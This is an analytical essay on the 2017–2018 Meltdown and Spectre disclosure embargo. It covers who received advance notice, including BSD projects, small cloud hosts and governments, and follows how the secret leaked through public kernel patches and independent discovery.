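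Sherrill added that DragonFly had fixes within about 48 hours of the announcement, so without the embargo it could have had them almost six months sooner. This overstates the delay, because DragonFly could not have released a fix in the summer of 2017 without showing attackers where to look. Early notice under an embargo would have given its users a patch about two days sooner, and its developers time to test it. The speed of the repair could even support Intel's case, because it suggests that some projects could manage without early notice.

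Phoronix's *OpenBSD Gets Mitigated For Meltdown CPU Vulnerability* put DragonFly first among the BSDs to defend against Meltdown. FreeBSD followed more than a month after disclosure with defences against both Meltdown and Spectre, and OpenBSD released its first Meltdown defence a few days later. FreeBSD had eleven days' notice over Christmas and DragonFly had none, so the order is little evidence that the notice helped. The comparison is limited, though, because the projects have different kernels and different numbers of developers, and FreeBSD's update covered more. Several months' notice would probably have helped OpenBSD, whose users waited more than a month for a defence.

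The lack of a contract was a smaller obstacle than it looks. FreeBSD's security team received its briefing under an NDA within days, during the holiday season. In June 2018, in a thread called *Embargo/Foundation questions, Intel CPU/speculation bugs*, a participant from the FreeBSD Foundation, the charity that supports the project, explained that developers bring a need to the Foundation and its lawyer helps put the agreement in place. On this view, FreeBSD's larger problems were finding the right people at Intel and having enough skilled volunteers. Rice had also thought that community projects often lack direct relationships with the makers, but he noted that even FreeBSD, which had relationships with many of them, heard very late. He attributed this to worry about leaks and saw no "malice or nastiness" in it.

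Corbet, who chaired the panel, pointed out that Linux developers already had a working process for secret reports and that the chip makers had not used it. Cook answered that the process was meant for software flaws, and that hardware flaws had come up much less often. So chip makers had no established way to report hardware flaws even to Linux, the largest free operating system, and had even less reason to know whom to contact at DragonFly. A neutral coordinator with a long list of contacts could have made up for this, and Manion wrote that CERT/CC's practice is to tell a wider set of makers than the chip companies did.

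### KRACK and the question of trust

An owner may also leave a project out because it doubts the project will keep quiet. Manion told the Senate that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a maker whose disclosure policy conflicts with the embargo, or that they cannot trust to cooperate. He said this might have been a factor with Meltdown and Spectre, and gave KRACK as an example.

KRACK was a set of flaws in the way Wi-Fi networks protect their traffic. Mathy Vanhoef, the Belgian researcher who found them, told OpenBSD about them in July 2017. De Raadt objected to the length of the embargo, arguing that it discourages volunteers to write a fix and then have to hold it back. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project release its patch without explaining its purpose. OpenBSD did so at the end of August, almost seven weeks before the flaws became public in October. Vanhoef later called his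 decision a mistake, because anyone who studied the patch might have found the flaws. He wrote that in future he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of an embargo.

OpenBSD's developers replied that they had acted with Vanhoef's permission and had broken no agreement, and his own account supports this. The episode shows that the project openly dislikes long embargoes and patches as early as it is allowed to, which is a real difficulty for an owner who needs seven months of silence. But this is a different fault from breaking a promise and has a different remedy. Under Manion's rule, an owner should notify such a maker shortly before publication, as Vanhoef proposed to do. OpenBSD received no such notice for Meltdown and Spectre.

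The timing also makes KRACK a weak explanation. When OpenBSD released its Wi-Fi patch, the chip makers had known about Spectre for three months and had not told the project. KRACK might explain why nobody told OpenBSD in the autumn, or in December, when FreeBSD received a briefing. It cannot explain why nobody told DragonFly. Intel did not give this reason to Congress, so KRACK's influence on the chip makers remains Manion's guess.

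The same dispute arose again in June 2018, over the smaller Intel flaw that became public early. Loganaden Velvindron (2018), in *Intel FP security issue*, told a public security mailing list that OpenBSD and DragonFly had both committed fixes for the rumoured flaw, and asked whether there was still any reason for an embargo. A critic quoted in isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling* claimed that someone had leaked the flaw to de Raadt, who then wanted to publish as soon as possible instead of working with other makers. The critic added that de Raadt had not broken any embargo he had agreed to.

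The claim of a leak is disputed. Firmware Security's *On Intel not talking to OpenBSD about recent FPU vuln* (2018) includes a denial, with an accusation of "inventing a storyline" against Bryan Cantrill, who was then at Joyent, a cloud company with its own operating system. Kroah-Hartman thought the BSD developers had worked out the flaw for themselves.

Whoever is right, OpenBSD had not promised to keep that flaw secret, because nobody had asked it to. Anyone who leaves a capable project out for lack of trust must hope that its developers won't hear a rumour or work out the flaw from other people's patches. De Raadt's attitude to long embargoes made it doubtful that he would have promised secrecy, but he still wanted to be told. Later in 2018 he complained that Intel had given OpenBSD no advance notice of Foreshadow either.

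Firmware Security proposed that chip makers publish a list of the operating systems whose makers they tell. Users could then decide whether to trust a system that was not on the list, or press the chip maker to add it. The list would be a small burden on the owner of an embargo, since it need not mention any particular flaw. Somebody would also have to defend each omission, whereas some of the omissions in 2017 may have been simple oversights.

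### Large clouds and small ones

Small cloud hosts had a different complaint, because most of them would never have written a fix. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build the software that separates one cloud customer from another, so any test of who could help with a fix would have included them. But they also compete with the small hosts for cloud customers. Manion wrote that by the time the flaws became public, major providers had applied updates that protected many users at once. Their smaller rivals, which used hardware from the same chip makers, began work that day.

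Frazelle called the informed companies an "exclusive club" and said nobody could tell where its boundary lay. She pointed out that small providers buy plenty of hardware from Intel and still heard nothing. Corbet said he would hate to see only the largest providers get this kind of information, since everyone else would then be at a competitive disadvantage. Manion would tell "major" service providers, because one notice to them protects the most people. His scheme would still give the advantage to firms that are already large.

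McLaughlin said that Divio, which had no advance notice, switched off access to many functions, so its customers' sites stayed up but nobody could change them. Three weeks later its platform was still not "100% back". Some hosts had enough staff to build their own kernels, she said, but many had to wait for the kernel developers or their distribution. Divio was running on an operating system that still lacked some of the fixes.

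It is less clear that the large clouds won business this way. Corbet asked the panel whether customers had switched providers, as the kernel developer Alan Cox had suggested they should be ready to do, and Frazelle did not know of anyone who had. Divio, which rents capacity from Amazon, also got some benefit from Amazon's early notice, because it could move some services to regions where the kernels already had the fixes. A host that ran its own machines could not do this. The companies' letters contain no sign that anyone set out to harm a rival, and the small hosts would have lost about as much if the owners had thought only of secrecy. But the owners were choosing among competing firms, and the people left out had no way to check how they chose.

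The owners replied that wider notice risked a leak, and Doerr gave this as the reason the chip makers could not tell everyone. There are many small hosts, and an owner who tells one has no fair reason to refuse the next. Manion accepted that wider notice carries this risk but still thought the companies had designed the process too much around preventing early disclosure.

Cook gave the best argument for starting with few people. He asked the panel to imagine that the secret had come out in July, when the fixes were still months away. By the same reasoning, the case for silence weakens as the fixes near completion, because a leak then exposes users for a shorter time. In December, a careless small host could have ended the secrecy perhaps two or three weeks early. Those weeks mattered, since several of the Spectre patches were in poor shape even in January, but a leak in July would have been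 much worse, and by December many people already knew.

A small host also needs much less information than an engineer who is writing a defence. Divio's main emergency step was to make sites read-only, which does not require knowing how the attack works. In the last week, Intel could have told such companies just that an urgent kernel update was coming on 9 January and that they should have staff on hand. This would fit Robinson's point about different levels of disclosure. Even a short warning risks alerting outsiders that something serious is on the way, and Cook said that for Spectre the words "speculative execution" were almost enough to give the secret away. A warning without those words would have been safer, though it would not have helped a company judge its own exposure, which was DigitalOcean's complaint.

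Some companies also need time to test patches. In *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), John Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the Senate and House committees, told CERT/CC that some companies must test patches extensively before applying them, and that failing to give those companies timely notice can significantly increase the risk. Arm seems to have come to agree. It had earlier reasoned that its implementation partners didn't need to know until the end because they had no fixes to write. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm again told its architecture partners early, but it also told the affected implementation partners about a month before publication, to give them longer to put the mitigations in place.

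## Whether governments should be told before the public

Governments could not have written the fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, but they run large networks, buy many computers and publish the advice that many organisations look for when a serious flaw appears. The chip makers did not tell the US government about the flaws before they became public, although several Chinese companies already knew.

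### When US officials heard

The House committee asked seven companies when they had told US-CERT and CERT/CC about the flaws. US-CERT was the US government's computer emergency team, part of the Department of Homeland Security. CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon, works closely with that department and belongs to an institute sponsored by the Defense Department, but it is not a government agency. Intel replied that both had learned of the flaws from the publication of 3 January 2018, and that it had spoken to US-CERT that day and again on 5 January. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the other six companies had told either body in advance.

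Officials gave matching accounts. According to US-CERT's alert, the department's cybersecurity centre became aware of the flaws on 3 January. The alert survives as *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018), published by CISA, the agency that now does US-CERT's work. A department official said the department had learned of the flaws from early news reports and "would have liked to have been notified", as quoted in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs*. Rob Joyce, then the White House's top cybersecurity official, said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, had not known either. Outsiders cannot check his statement.

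Senator Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk (2018). Lynch (2018), in *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn*, described a letter from Thune and Representative Walden that put one company's notice, presumably IBM's, about a month before publication. Lynch wrote that the company had told "CERT", but he seems to have mixed up the two bodies. Thune said that no company had brought in CERT/CC, and Manion testified to the same effect. Will Dormann, an analyst there, told The Verge that CERT/CC knew nothing until the researchers' websites went live. Sri Sridharan, director of the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, quoted Dormann in evidence to the Senate Commerce Committee.

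If IBM told US-CERT, the warning did not reach the people who wrote its alert or the official who spoke to the press. IBM may have told another agency instead. Either way, the warning made no visible difference to the government's advice in January.

Intel wrote that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January but that the leak came first. It had not begun by 3 January, so governments would have had at most six days' notice, after seven months of work. Intel also wrote that it "promptly briefed governments and others" after the leak, which suggests that it had briefed no government, American or foreign, before then. Kim testified that Arm had not contacted the US government before publication either. She did not say whether Arm, which is based in Cambridge, England, had told the British government. MeriTalk reported her as saying that Arm did notify Washington in advance, but in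 her written testimony she said this only of the fourth variant, later in 2018.

### Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei

In late January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some large customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Journal relied on unnamed people and on some of the companies involved, and The Register noted that the report gave no dates. Senator John Thune later said his committee had confirmed that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had also learned of the flaws before they were made public, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

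Under their own rules, the companies had good reason to include these firms. Lenovo has to pass Intel's microcode on to the owners of its computers, many of whom live outside China. It used the early notice to have advice ready for its customers on 3 January. Alibaba rents out shared machines, which Meltdown put most at risk. Thune conceded that Huawei's inclusion was "perhaps necessary".

The senators worried that the Chinese state might have learned of the flaws through these firms and used them. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because the authorities there routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. Lynch reports that by July, Thune and Walden were writing that the Chinese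 government had likely received the warning before the American government did.

Williams was reasoning from general practice, and nobody has produced evidence about this case. Intel wrote that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, but this is weak reassurance because Kim testified that Arm cannot detect whether anyone has used them. Whether Beijing knew will probably never be settled. Even if it did not, the senators had a good complaint, because Intel trusted Lenovo, whose communications a foreign government could read, before it trusted the US government's own emergency team.

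### The advice to replace the processor

US-CERT and CERT/CC had to advise the public about Meltdown and Spectre on the day they learned of them. US-CERT's first notice, CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2018), was a few sentences long and referred readers to a CERT/CC note and to Microsoft and Mozilla pages. US-CERT then advised that the only remedy for Spectre was to replace the processor with an unaffected one.

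In *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, published on 5 January, the security writer Bruce Schneier called US-CERT's recommendation to replace affected processors "ridiculous security advice". He wrote that it was also unworkable, because nearly every major processor of the past 20 years was vulnerable to some form of the attacks and there was nothing safe to buy. He agreed that only new hardware would solve the problem completely. US-CERT was right about the eventual repair, but had presented it as something people could do that week.

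It soon changed its position and said that patches from the makers were enough, according to The Register. The revision log of CISA's alert, first issued on 4 January, lists changes to the solutions section on 9 and 18 January. The advice stood for five days if the first change removed it, or two weeks if the second did. In the final version, CISA advises readers to follow guidance from their hardware and software makers and to test patches before installing them.

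A short briefing from the chip makers would probably have prevented the mistaken advice to replace processors, because they had no redesigned ones to sell. At the end of January, Intel was still promising its first design changes against the flaws for later that year. The advice probably did little direct harm, since nobody could follow it. But US-CERT and CERT/CC were the obvious places for companies outside the embargo to look for an explanation, and in the first days both were still working out what the flaws were.

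US-CERT was more useful once it had information to work from. On 4 January it listed links to more than 20 makers' pages. In April it warned that Microsoft's own Meltdown patches for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 had let ordinary programs read and write the kernel's memory, and told users to install a newer patch. With a few weeks' notice, it could also have had advice ready on the first day about how urgently different users needed the updates. Manion gave such advice to the Senate in July, saying that shared machines such as those in the cloud faced the greatest risk, that individual users might gain little from the updates, and that operators of industrial control systems shouldn't install them without significant testing.

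### The case for leaving governments out

The companies never set out their whole argument in one place, but most of it appears in their letters and Manion's testimony. The argument is that governments cannot write the fix, that every recipient adds to the risk of a leak, that some governments attack computers as well as defend them, and that there is no fair way to choose which governments to tell.

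Intel told The Register that the standard practice was to work first with industry to develop and deploy fixes. This was a good reason to leave governments out in June 2017, when nobody had a fix to deploy and governments could not write one. It was a poor reason by December, because Intel had already told customers that would only test and install the fixes, and the US government is also a customer, with a great many machines. Six months after publication, Senator Maggie Hassan was still asking how many government machines had the flaws and whether all had received the updates.

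Intel also wrote that the industrial control systems in the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, were probably at low risk. Many of these computers, which control machinery, run only a built-in program or have no network connection, and the attacks work only on a machine that runs untrusted code. That may well be right about a power station's controllers, but it does not cover the ordinary computers in a hospital or a government office.

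IT Pro's *Intel didn't warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public* reported that Intel saw no need to tell the authorities because no hacker had exploited the flaws. In its letter, however, Intel made that point about infrastructure and other technology companies, and gave the leak as its reason for notifying the government late.

CERT/CC warns in its guide to coordinated disclosure that the chance of an embargo failing grows "dramatically" as more parties join, and it advises shorter embargoes for large cases. But Manion testified that he knew of "zero" leaks by US-CERT, its sister team for industrial systems, or the centre that housed both. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC itself had told.

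That is a good record, but Manion works closely with these teams and could speak only of leaks he had heard about. Few of those cases can have involved a secret as valuable as a way to read memory on almost any computer. Other parts of the US government have lost such secrets. In April 2017, two months before Project Zero's first report, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that researchers widely attribute to the NSA. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that May, used one of them.

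The added risk of a leak from telling a government depends on how many people already know. By December 2017 chip makers, software companies, cloud providers and computer makers knew of the flaws, so telling a few analysts at US-CERT would hardly have raised the risk. Telling twenty governments, each of which passed the news to several agencies, would have raised it a good deal more. The risk of a leak is therefore mainly an argument against telling many governments, or telling any of them early.

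**Some governments exploit vulnerabilities as well as defend against them.** Manion suggested that companies could choose governments they trusted to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. But one state can have both offensive and defensive agencies. A company that told the Department of Homeland Security would have to trust it not to tell the NSA, or trust the NSA not to use the information. Senator Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat on the committee, treated the agencies as equally entitled to notice when he complained that minor companies had heard before US-CERT, the department and the NSA.

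A company can reduce this danger by limiting what it discloses. A team that writes public advice needs to know which products are affected, when the flaw will be made public and what people should install, but it does not need working attack code. With Spectre this would have helped only a little, because merely mentioning speculative execution revealed so much. Giving shorter notice would have helped more. An agency told two weeks before publication has two weeks to exploit the flaw before defenders know to watch for it. That is a real advantage, though many machines stay unpatched long after a flaw becomes public. Sridharan told the Senate committee that at least 25 per cent of users do not install the patches they need.

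Excluding the US government did not reliably keep the flaws secret from other governments. If Williams was right about monitoring in China, the companies in effect told the Chinese government about flaws that both governments had the means to exploit.

**Companies have no fair rule for choosing which governments to tell.** Manion reported that companies had given fairness as a reason for telling none. Governments are both customers and regulators, so a company that warns one may be favouring a powerful buyer or giving in to an authority that can punish it. But Intel had already chosen some customers over others when it told large cloud companies and not small ones, so unwillingness to choose is a weak reason for telling no governments.

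One company, Microsoft, did have a rule. Its Government Security Program promises qualifying governments notice of flaws five days before publication. Publication was planned for 9 January, so that notice was due on 4 January, one day after the flaws became public. Intel's planned briefings failed in the same way. A short notice period counted back from the planned date gives governments no warning if the secret comes out early. A month's notice, such as IBM seems to have given, would have reached governments before the leak, which came six days early. Manion also thought it unclear how such a programme settles conflicts with a company's other agreements. Microsoft might, for example, owe a government a warning about a flaw that it had promised a chip maker to keep secret.

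Manion did not believe that one global coordinator could handle nearly every such case. He preferred to formalize an existing loose network, in which CERT/CC sometimes shares reports with coordinators in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, all of them tied to their governments. National emergency teams could also join a group whose members agree to keep embargoes and restrict what they share. Any government could then try to qualify, instead of companies choosing privately which governments to tell. Trust would remain a problem, because a state that attacks computers could make the same promise, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe it. Manion accepted that government involvement might put companies off, and mentioned charities or independent businesses as other possible coordinators.

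I think the four claims together support telling a few defensive teams late in the embargo. The case for telling none is clear only for the first weeks or months, when governments had nothing to prepare.

### The hearing of July 2018

The committee held its hearing on 11 July 2018. The witnesses, listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2018), were Kim, Manion, Sridharan, an official from the government's standards institute and the president of Dakota State University. Intel declined to testify. Thune said it should have attended, and Intel's spokesman would not tell CyberScoop why it did not.

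Kim, the only witness from a chip company, said that Arm had not told officials because the flaws were "a very, very unprecedented event", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures*. This explains little, since Arm told some of its partners about them within ten days. She also said that Arm flew its chief architect from Cambridge to Washington to brief the Department of Homeland Security before the fourth variant became public. Thune said that several companies had told the government about newer variants more than a month ahead. They were evidently able to do so within months of saying that the usual practice was to tell industry first.

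Manion told the senators that the department's wait to hear was "probably too long", particularly for a new type of flaw. He said he was "stumped" as to why the companies had not told the government promptly, as by his account they usually had before. Homeland Security, the NSA, the military and the FBI all had some responsibility for national cybersecurity, and Sridharan asked which of them the researchers should have told, and whether the researchers had a duty to tell any. He wanted Congress to make particular agencies responsible.

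Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's suppliers to notify Homeland Security promptly of flaws that could weaken federal systems. This would give one government notice because it is a customer. The companies said they wanted to avoid such favouritism, but this would at least be a published rule. Thune told reporters he would rather see the problem solved without a mandate. The law firm Wiley Rein judged in *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk* (Wiley Connect, 2018) that legislation on disclosure was "far from imminent".

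### "Available" and "in place"

Six days after the hearing, Thune and Walden wrote to CERT/CC. Many of the companies had defended the embargo by citing CERT/CC's guide to disclosure, though they had not told CERT/CC about the flaws. They had also argued that secrecy was needed until patches were "in place", "delivered" or "implemented". The two chairmen pointed out that an available patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Intel had written that by the time of the leak "significant mitigations were already available and in place", which was true of the large clouds but not of the companies that began work on 3 January.

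The distinction between making a patch available and getting it installed matters for governments because they can help only with the second.

CERT/CC replied on 26 July, and its guide now reproduces part of the reply. CERT/CC agreed about the wording but rejected the idea that an embargo should last until everyone affected could apply the patches. That wait might never end, because some users never hear of a patch, some patches get stuck among suppliers, and some organisations decide not to install them. It would also be impossible to tell everyone affected in private. CERT/CC wrote that public disclosure is how most people are notified.

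The guide makes an exception for operators of infrastructure, such as water systems, power grids and hospitals, which often need extra time to test a patch. It recommends giving them early notice of the flaw or early access to the fix where practical. A processor company does not know most of these operators, but a national emergency team is more likely to, which is a reason to tell the team first.

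### Three newer rules, applied to 2017

Since 2018, governments have stopped relying solely on companies to volunteer information about security flaws. China has gone furthest. Since September 2021, its rules on security flaws in network products have required makers to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if there is no fix and no one has exploited the flaw.

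If these rules had applied in 2017, Lenovo would probably have had to report the flaws within two days of Intel telling it. If Lenovo was among the computer makers that Intel told on 29 November, the ministry would have known by 1 December, more than a month before US-CERT. A non-disclosure agreement with Intel would probably not have excused Lenovo from a legal duty in China. Williams's guess about monitoring would no longer matter, because the government would have been legally entitled to the report.

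The owner of an embargo can now either leave Chinese makers out until the last days, which delays fixes for their customers around the world, or include them and assume that the Chinese government will know within two days. If it includes them, it has little reason to keep the news from other countries' emergency teams, since the government it might worry about most will already know.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital parts, also sets reporting deadlines. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes the protection of security researchers, gave 11 September 2026 as the start of the reporting duties. According to the bulletin, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must report a flaw only when there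 is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it, but they may report other flaws voluntarily.

The Act would not have required the chip makers to report the flaws in 2017. Intel had no indication that anyone had exploited them, so it could have kept silent for the same seven months. Requiring evidence of exploitation also suits this kind of flaw badly, because attacks through the cache leave little trace and makers will seldom have evidence of them. The condition keeps European authorities from collecting a store of unpatched flaws that an intruder could steal, but it also delays notice to them. The Chinese law gives authorities earlier notice at the risk of such a theft.

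The United States has chosen a voluntary scheme. On 14 July 2026 the White House's National Cyber Director, together with the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War, announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure will use it to coordinate scanning, check what they find, avoid duplicating work and decide which patches to distribute first.

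Gold Eagle would have given the companies of 2017 one answer to Sridharan's question about whom to tell, and a way to reach the infrastructure operators that Intel did not think it needed to warn, though Intel would not have had to use it. It also seems designed for large numbers of ordinary flaws that a patch can repair, whereas the chip makers had a single flaw in the design of their products, and the partial defences took months to build. Telling a clearinghouse with many members in June would have been unwise. By December, when microcode was about to go out to computer makers, it could have been sensible, provided that Gold Eagle can restrict a report to the few members who need it.

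## Leak, inference and independent discovery: how the secret came out

Intel said it told few companies and no governments because of the risk of a leak. Both Intel and Manion later called the events of early January 2018 a leak, a word that suggests an insider talked. But a secret can also come out when an outsider infers it from what insiders visibly do or makes the same discovery independently. All three happened to some degree during the Meltdown and Spectre embargo. Telling fewer people guards mainly against insiders talking, and does little to stop outsiders from studying public patches or following the same line of research.

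### What people said

Some insiders seem to have talked. Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*, a security company's blog post from the week after publication, reports that rumours of a serious hardware problem began to spread as early as the Black Hat conference in the summer of 2017, with senior security staff at large companies saying that something major was coming but giving few details. Corbet also wrote that rumours of an undisclosed processor flaw had been going round before mid-November.

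Neither account names anyone, and both appeared after the flaws were public, when people could easily remember vague talk as a warning. Someone who knew only that something was wrong with processors would also have been far from knowing how to read a machine's memory. Rumours like these can lead researchers to look for flaws, but none of the people who later found these ones has said that a rumour prompted the search.

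Edge reported that Corbet told the January panel of a more serious rumour, that the flaws had been for sale before disclosure. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the panel, thought state agencies had probably learned of the flaws at the same time as the companies, by monitoring their communications. Nobody has confirmed either claim. The public would not have noticed such a sale or such monitoring, so 3 January is only the latest date on which the secret could have ended.

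### Patches that anyone could read

The first public clue was a patch written for another purpose. The Graz researchers posted KAISER to the Linux kernel's mailing list on 4 May 2017, four weeks before Project Zero's first report. They wanted to protect kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR), which puts the kernel at a different place in memory each time the machine starts, so that an attacker who has found a bug in the kernel doesn't know which addresses to target. Researchers had published several ways of finding the kernel's location despite KASLR, and KAISER blocked them.

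On 31 October Dave Hansen, the Intel engineer, posted a heavily modified version of the Graz team's patch as a series of 23 patches. *KAISER* (Hansen, 2017) gave the same purpose as the Graz team and described only attacks that find where the kernel is in memory, although Intel had known for at least three months that an attacker could read what the kernel contains. Hansen reported that a typical program lost about 5 per cent of its speed and that the worst case he had seen lost roughly 30 per cent. In a test that only made very quick requests to the kernel, the machine fell from 5.2 million requests a second to 3.0 million, or to 2.2 million without a feature of newer Intel chips that reduces the slowdown.

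On 15 November Corbet (2017) reported on the patches in *KAISER*, an article for LWN, the Linux news site he edits, and remarked on how rapidly they were developing. That month Microsoft began sending a similar change to testers of early versions of Windows. On 4 December Gleixner (2017) reposted the Linux work in *x86/entry/64/paravirt* as 60 patches under its new name, kernel page-table isolation.

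By 20 December the series had reached version 163. LWN's *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* said that developers would ordinarily debate for years a change that was so basic and slowed the kernel. Torvalds had already accepted some preparatory patches late in the release cycle, when he would normally take only important fixes, and he expected the rest to go into older kernels too. The article concluded that the work had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". The only purpose it gave for the patch was protecting the kernel's location. On 30 December, *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (Corbet, 2017) reported that Torvalds had taken the whole set, again unusually late in the cycle.

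Over Christmas, Tom Lendacky, an AMD engineer, revealed a clue to the mechanism in a message to the kernel mailing list. The new code treated every x86 processor as insecure, including AMD's, so AMD's customers would have lost performance to a defence they did not need. Lendacky explained that AMD's design does not let a program's memory references reach more privileged data, "including speculative references". He could have said only that AMD chips were unaffected, but his mention of speculation let readers infer that the attack on other chips must involve it.

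His message is hard to classify. AMD had been part of the embargo since 1 June, so in one sense this was a leak from an insider. But he was justifying a technical exception and may not have known the whole secret. Readers also still had to work out the attack from what he wrote.

### Three days in January

On 1 January a software developer who did not usually follow security spent a few hours putting the clues together and published the result as python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018). Somebody had removed comments from the code, and the main documentation file was missing. The kernel applied the change at startup and only on affected processors, as it does for a well-known fault in old Pentium chips. E-mail addresses from Intel, Amazon and Google appeared in the discussion. The developer correctly concluded that the hardware had a flaw, that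 the flaw was under embargo, and that cloud companies had the most to fear.

The author wrongly guessed that the attack used Rowhammer, a way of corrupting memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, because the Graz team had announced a new form of it in early December. The author also suspected an attack from a virtual machine on its hypervisor. This was closer, since Horn had built one with Spectre, but page-table isolation does not stop that attack, so the author could not have inferred it from the patch.

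A day later, two reporters got much further in The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). They picked out the word "speculative" in Lendacky's message and suggested that Intel's chips might run instructions on forbidden memory before checking permission. They connected this with a July 2017 blog post by the security researcher Anders Fogh, who had tried to read the kernel's memory this way and failed. They also argued that companies would not rush out such large changes merely to hide the kernel's location. Amazon had told customers to expect a major security update that Friday, and Microsoft had scheduled restarts of its cloud machines for 10 January.

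The Register presented this as unconfirmed, but it described Meltdown fairly accurately. It missed Spectre. The article treated the flaw as Intel's alone and page-table isolation as the remedy, but Spectre affected all three chip makers and needed other defences.

A working attack followed on 3 January. *Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (m3griffi, 2018), a message to a University of Waterloo mailing list, quoted an update from The Register. According to the update, a doctoral student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had written a program that read the kernel's memory and had posted evidence of it on Twitter. The message was sent at 4.03 p.m. Eastern time (1.03 p.m. in California).

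That was an hour after Intel's first public statement and an hour before its conference call, according to the times in a Taipei Times reconstruction based on interviews with several of the discoverers. Shortly before the call, AMD issued its own statement, saying it expected "the security research to be published later today", as quoted in *Intel CPU Design Flaw Necessitates Kernel Page Table Isolation* (2018), a dated round-up on a technology blog. So an outsider had a working attack on Meltdown before Project Zero published anything.

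The student may have started work before The Register's article appeared, but the order of events fits Linton's explanation that secrecy had begun to do more harm than good. Project Zero then published all three variants, although outsiders had worked out only one. Keeping Spectre secret would have been difficult, because by then security researchers interested in processors were reading about speculative execution.

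### A cover story for one flaw

Companies normally write embargoed patches in private. Corbet told the January panel that Meltdown was the exception, and that developers could work in public only because the KAISER patches had another plausible, "if highly suspect", reason behind them. That reason was true, and the Graz team had published it before the embargo existed. Developers could therefore post, debate and test page-table isolation in public without mentioning Meltdown. LWN's December article noted how many experienced developers had worked on the code.

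The Spectre defences had no such cover story. A programmer who adds a barrier after a safety check has to explain that it stops the processor from running ahead. Retpoline likewise exists only to stop the processor from guessing. Cook's remark that the words "speculative execution" almost gave the secret away applies to any honest description of either patch. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, recalls a 2016 attack that located the kernel through the processor's branch predictor. Retpoline might have passed as an answer to that attack, but this explanation would have led curious readers to branch prediction. The Spectre fixes stayed private, and were in worse shape than the Meltdown fix when the news broke.

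The cover story explained what page-table isolation did, but not why anyone would accept the slowdown. Randomisation is a last line of defence, and the New Year's Day blogger noted that somebody publishes a new way round it about every six months. Torvalds is known for blocking patches that slow Linux down, and Rice, of FreeBSD, saw "a lovely bit of irony" in people growing suspicious because he had let this one through. Cook imagined their reaction as "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong".

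The attempts at concealment also made people suspicious. A missing documentation file is a clue only because kernel developers usually write one. A cover story for a patch therefore has to explain the patch's urgency and the slowdown it causes, as well as its function. The companies could have merged the change slowly, to match its stated purpose, but it would not have been ready in time.

Companies that do not publish their source code could hide more. Apple had put its own version of the defence into a macOS update, and Alex Ionescu, a specialist in operating-system kernels, described it publicly on 3 January, after the story was out. But he had also spotted the change in Windows, so keeping source code private makes such changes harder to detect without hiding them completely.

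### The other discoverers

Horn found the flaws in April 2017, according to the Taipei Times, and three other groups each reported one of them to the chip makers before publication. Paul Kocher, whose paper explained Spectre, reported that flaw independently of Horn. Cyberus Technology, a German IT company, and the Graz team each reported Meltdown. Fogh came close to finding the flaws but reported nothing.

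Fogh worked at G DATA Advanced Analytics, a consulting firm, and studied processors mostly in his spare time. In his account, he connected speculative execution with attacks on the kernel around New Year 2017, while preparing a talk. In March 2017, during other people's talks at a conference, he got a Spectre-style attack to work against code he had added to a small hypervisor himself, a much easier target than real software. Later that month he visited Graz and pitched the idea of a kernel attack to Daniel Gruss and Michael Schwarz. All three were busy and sceptical, so they finished a different project first.

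Fogh returned to the problem in July, in the evenings, and on 28 July published what he called a negative result. He could show that Intel chips keep executing instructions speculatively after a program tries to read forbidden memory, but not that the program could extract the data. He also mentioned unfinished work on something like Spectre, which he called "Pandora's box". Horn had already reported his own findings by then and had not seen Fogh's work.

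From the ninth week of the embargo, anyone could read about the central idea behind Meltdown. Few people reacted, probably because Fogh's post described a failed attempt. The researchers best placed to pursue the idea did not believe the attack could work. Gruss recalls telling Fogh that the chip makers would have caught such an obvious hole in testing.

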